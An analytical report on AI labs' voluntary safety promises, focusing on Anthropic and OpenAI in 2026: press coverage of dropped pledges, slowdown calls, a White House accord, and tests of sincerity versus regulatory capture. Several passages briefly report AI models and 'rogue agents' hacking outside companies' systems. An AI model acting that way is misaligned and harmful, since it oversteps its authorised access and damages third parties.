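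None of the federal bills has become law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the labs would operate mainly under their own rules and the state and European laws until July 2028.

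## How reporters and critics respond to voluntary rules

No law yet covers many of the labs' promises, so bad publicity is often the main penalty for breaking one. That penalty depends on four steps: a company publishes a promise, an outsider notices that the company has changed or broken it, reporters cover the story, and customers, staff, investors or legislators respond in a way that hurts the company.

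Suppose outsiders notice half of all breaches, reporters cover half of those, and a third of the covered breaches lead to a penalty for the company. Only one breach in 12 would then carry a penalty, which would have to exceed about $20 billion to deter a lab that stood to gain $1.7 billion, as in the earlier example.

### Where publicity works and where it fails

Publicity can change a company's conduct within days when that conduct affects customers directly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model to the public. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests. Customers who pay for the best model have good reason to complain about getting a weaker one, and the company could probably fix the problem easily.

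Staff can sometimes force a company to make a promise. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that many Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Google declined to renew the contract and pledged not to use AI in weapons. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025 and does not seem to have restored it.

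Outsiders often don't notice when a company changes its rules. Anthropic helps by publishing marked-up texts of most revisions to its scaling policy, but Zhu found that companies' own summaries of their changes are unreliable. Outsiders depend heavily on one small group, the Midas Project, to spot changes.

Insiders sometimes notice a danger long before the public hears of it. Basu cites a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation, which revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By the time reporters had the story, it was too late to prevent the harm, though publicity could still punish the company.

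Kept promises are hard to check too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders can check the date and the original wording, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. Few reporters are likely to investigate a goal that a company says it met three months early.

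### Coverage of the dropped pause duty

When Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, it announced the change, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed it with *TIME*. The headlines were harsh. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the promise "basically pointless" when rivals were racing ahead. CNN also used "ditches" in a report carried by CP24 (2026), while Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to Pentagon pressure.

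These reporters relied mainly on Anthropic's own documents and the *TIME* interview, in which Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CNN asked Anthropic for comment but did not get an immediate reply. PC Gamer quoted the original promise to pause and compared it with the new policy, but misnamed one of the new documents. Engadget repeated the views of Chris Painter, an outside expert at METR, who had told *TIME* that he liked the new risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling", a series of small retreats that never seem alarming on their own.

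Reports differed on whether the new policy was connected to pressure from the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use on the day the policy came out. Engadget called this "the elephant in the room" and noted that neither the company's announcement nor *TIME* had mentioned it. CNN wrote that it was unclear whether the two were connected, and the evidence supports its caution. Karnofsky had been pressing for the revision for a year, and the jailbreak goal in the roadmap released with the new policy dates from 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. The wider dispute with the Pentagon could still have affected the timing.

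Readers could also have confused two different sets of rules. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on what customers may do with its models, whereas the scaling policy governs how the company develops and protects them. Engadget wrote that Anthropic was changing the policy "to lower safety guardrails", but the company had removed a promise about the future and had promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. The law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) was more exact. It described the policy as "public but non-binding" and specified that Anthropic would no longer commit on its own to certain delays.

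CNN, Engadget and PC Gamer did not mention that Anthropic's policy had included an exception for cases where rivals were less careful since October 2024. They also did not report what OpenAI, Google or Meta had promised, or that OpenAI had loosened its release rule ten months earlier, so readers could see that Anthropic had retreated but not whether its new policy was weaker than its rivals'.

### Coverage of the calls to slow down

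When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, the companies had done little that reporters could check. Most reporters quoted his essay and the supportive posts that followed. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in *The New York Times*, said other executives had "quickly signed on to the effort", although they had only posted their agreement on social media. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), in *The Business Times*, was more careful and warned below its headline that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

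Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether the move was really a turning point. But the same web page had another title, about why the two companies "Are Slowing Down AI Progress", which implied that the slowdown had already begun.

Some outlets quoted people other than the chief executives who agreed with one another. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, based on AFP and Reuters reports, quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". It also quoted President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. A Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) contrasted Amodei with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who urged the industry to "run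 as fast as you can". Both men have money at stake; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that a faster race would require.

The best evidence of actual restraint came ten days before the essay, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had halted some training. But the report was based on the companies' own disclosures, and outsiders still could not measure how much work had stopped.

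Reporters sometimes misdescribed actions as well. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model. CNN and Fortune both ran headlines about a pause in releases: *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A pause in releases would keep finished products from customers, but the model Anthropic delayed did not exist yet.

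Ortutay, writing for the Associated Press, correctly reported a training delay alongside METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Together these were more informative than either alone, because a company can delay one model while its research as a whole speeds up.

### Coverage of the White House accord

Most headlines about the 29 September accord used the president's language. The Associated Press put "self-police" in its headline, and CBS News ran *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. CBS News at least included the word "voluntary", so readers could tell that "binding" did not mean legally binding.

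Rugaber and colleagues at the Associated Press also noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, though they did not say which company had done what. They quoted three academics with different views. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that leads labs to make unsafe decisions.

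Basu distinguished most clearly between what the companies promised and what they did. He reported that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, it also launched products designed to make AI more independent, and that the *New York Times* story about the company's ignored warnings came out during Altman's keynote speech. He also contrasted Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with the Trump adviser David Sacks, who presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

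Nobody could yet check whether the companies were complying. Each of the six signatories should have hired an outside auditor by 31 December, and reporters could then ask them all to name theirs. Asking would take about an afternoon and might do more to enforce the accord than any of the coverage in September.

### Why a broken promise can cost more than none

Reporters can easily write a story about a lab that drops a strict promise, but they have nothing to report when a lab never made one. Research in other fields suggests that audiences also react more strongly to a broken promise than to the absence of one.

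The political scientist Michael Tomz tested this with American voters in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He described to them a foreign crisis in which the president either stayed out from the start or threatened to intervene and then backed down. The outcome was the same, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. In a later experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty shrank when the president justified backing down with new information.

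Studies of companies have found similar effects. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found that people thought a company more hypocritical when it announced a social responsibility policy before news of conflicting behaviour than when it announced the policy afterwards. Jay Janney and Steve Gove (2011) studied how investors reacted when American companies admitted to backdating stock options to enrich executives. Share prices fell less for companies with a general reputation for responsibility, but more for those with a reputation for good corporate governance, because the scandal was about governance.

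Jillian Jordan and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people resent hypocrites because condemning bad behaviour gives them a false reputation for behaving well. In the experiments, people were much more forgiving of those who admitted to doing what they condemned. On this account, the extra criticism of Anthropic is not simply unfair, because its promise had won it trust that a lab without such a promise never had.

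The penalty may still discourage companies from making promises. Suppose a lab gains 10 from making a promise but has a 30% chance of later withdrawing it and losing 40. The lab should expect to lose 2, so it does better to make no promise. If critics also penalized labs by 5 for making no promise, promising would be the better choice. Forgiving every well-explained withdrawal would also encourage promises, but they would be worth less because labs could break them with little penalty.

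There is some evidence that companies keep quiet about voluntary environmental commitments. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, nearly a quarter of the companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. One possible reason is that they feared criticism.

Anthropic's roadmap and its experimental 14-day wait fit the same pattern, since neither is a firm commitment. However, its lawyers would probably have advised loose wording before a stock market listing anyway.

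Critics of Anthropic have become more active. Nolan's November report describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement from a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But their anger is at least partly about what Anthropic is building. The protesters were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, and some of the researchers who have broken with the company think it has pushed the whole industry closer to that. OpenAI has faced a state lawsuit after its models attacked outside systems, so a company can face worse consequences for an accident than for withdrawing a promise.

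### Publicity, capture and rivals' costs

Critics accuse companies that volunteer for strict rules of seeking praise for doing little, of stalling to avoid a law, and of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The last two charges conflict, because a company pursuing capture would want a law.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat warnings of catastrophic AI as a form of hype, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. This may explain some warnings, but a warning that helps sales can still be true, and labs' models have since broken into real companies' systems.

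David Sacks, then a White House official, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar charge the next month, saying the aim was to regulate open-weight models out of existence. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and whose main duties fall only on developers with large revenues. He added that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. This is a good reply about SB 53, but it is less convincing for the bill Anthropic circulated in 2026, which would have replaced state laws with weaker federal rules.

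Economists have long known that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $60 million a year. A lab with 50 million subscribers pays $1.20 per subscriber, while a rival with 2 million pays $30. If the rival has to raise its prices, the larger lab might be able to charge each subscriber $5 more a year without losing any. That would bring in an extra $250 million, which is $190 million more than the rule costs the lab. A revenue threshold like California's removes most of this advantage, but it also exempts small developers of dangerous models.

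Several of these charges appear in EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, which publishes work by academics. It argued that a slowdown could put off strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and that costly standards and chip export limits could stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from catching up. It also suggested that a safety pause could let overstretched labs recover some of their costs and give them an excuse for a plateau in their models' performance.

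Later events have weakened some of these arguments. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which is evidence against a plateau, and the leading federal bills have become stronger since the calls for a slowdown. Amodei openly accepts the charge about China, since he wants export controls to slow its developers. He may be sincere even though the same controls would protect Anthropic's sales.

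Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, covered a different worry for Fox Business, that regulation could stifle innovation. That objection applies to strict rules whether the companies behind them are sincere or cynical.

### How to tell a sincere rule from a self-serving one

A company's conduct reveals its motives only if a self-serving company would have acted differently. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If a sincere lab would keep an easy rule 95% of the time and a self-serving one 90%, seeing the lab keep it raises the observer's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to only 51%. If the rule is hard to keep, and the figures are 80% and 20%, the observer's confidence rises to 80%.

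It therefore helps to ask who pays for a rule, whether it favours large companies, and whether the company keeps it at a loss.

| Rule | Who pays | Does it favour large firms? | Has the company kept it at a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to pause | Anthropic | No | No, it withdrew the duty without ever announcing a pause under it |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic | No | Yes |
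| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | OpenAI | No | Yes, for a few weeks and after a security incident |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic, if rivals carry on | No | The cost is still unclear |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Every lab it covers | It depends on the exemptions | There is no such rule yet |
| White House accord | The six signatories, probably little | Not directly | The first deadlines are on 31 December |

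The military dispute is the strongest evidence that Anthropic is sincere about its limits. According to Cravath, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, so the company risked far more than its Pentagon contract. Keeping its limits also won Anthropic admirers, which had some commercial benefit. But Jack Shanahan, one of those admirers, had little reason to take its side, since he is the retired general who led Project Maven when Google withdrew. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than he had had for Google's.

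Anthropic's training delay is harder to judge, because investors did not seem to mind it. Ortutay reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that a safer company would be worth more, or that six weeks would make little difference. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours, which Nolan reported, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's share price isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

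Anthropic's staffing decisions are more informative. According to Nolan, the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. These people could have worked on its next product instead, though they may still produce something Anthropic can sell, because customers also want secure and reliable models.

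If Anthropic extended the delay in January, after a rival had released a stronger model and Anthropic had begun to lose customers, that would be much better evidence than the original six weeks.
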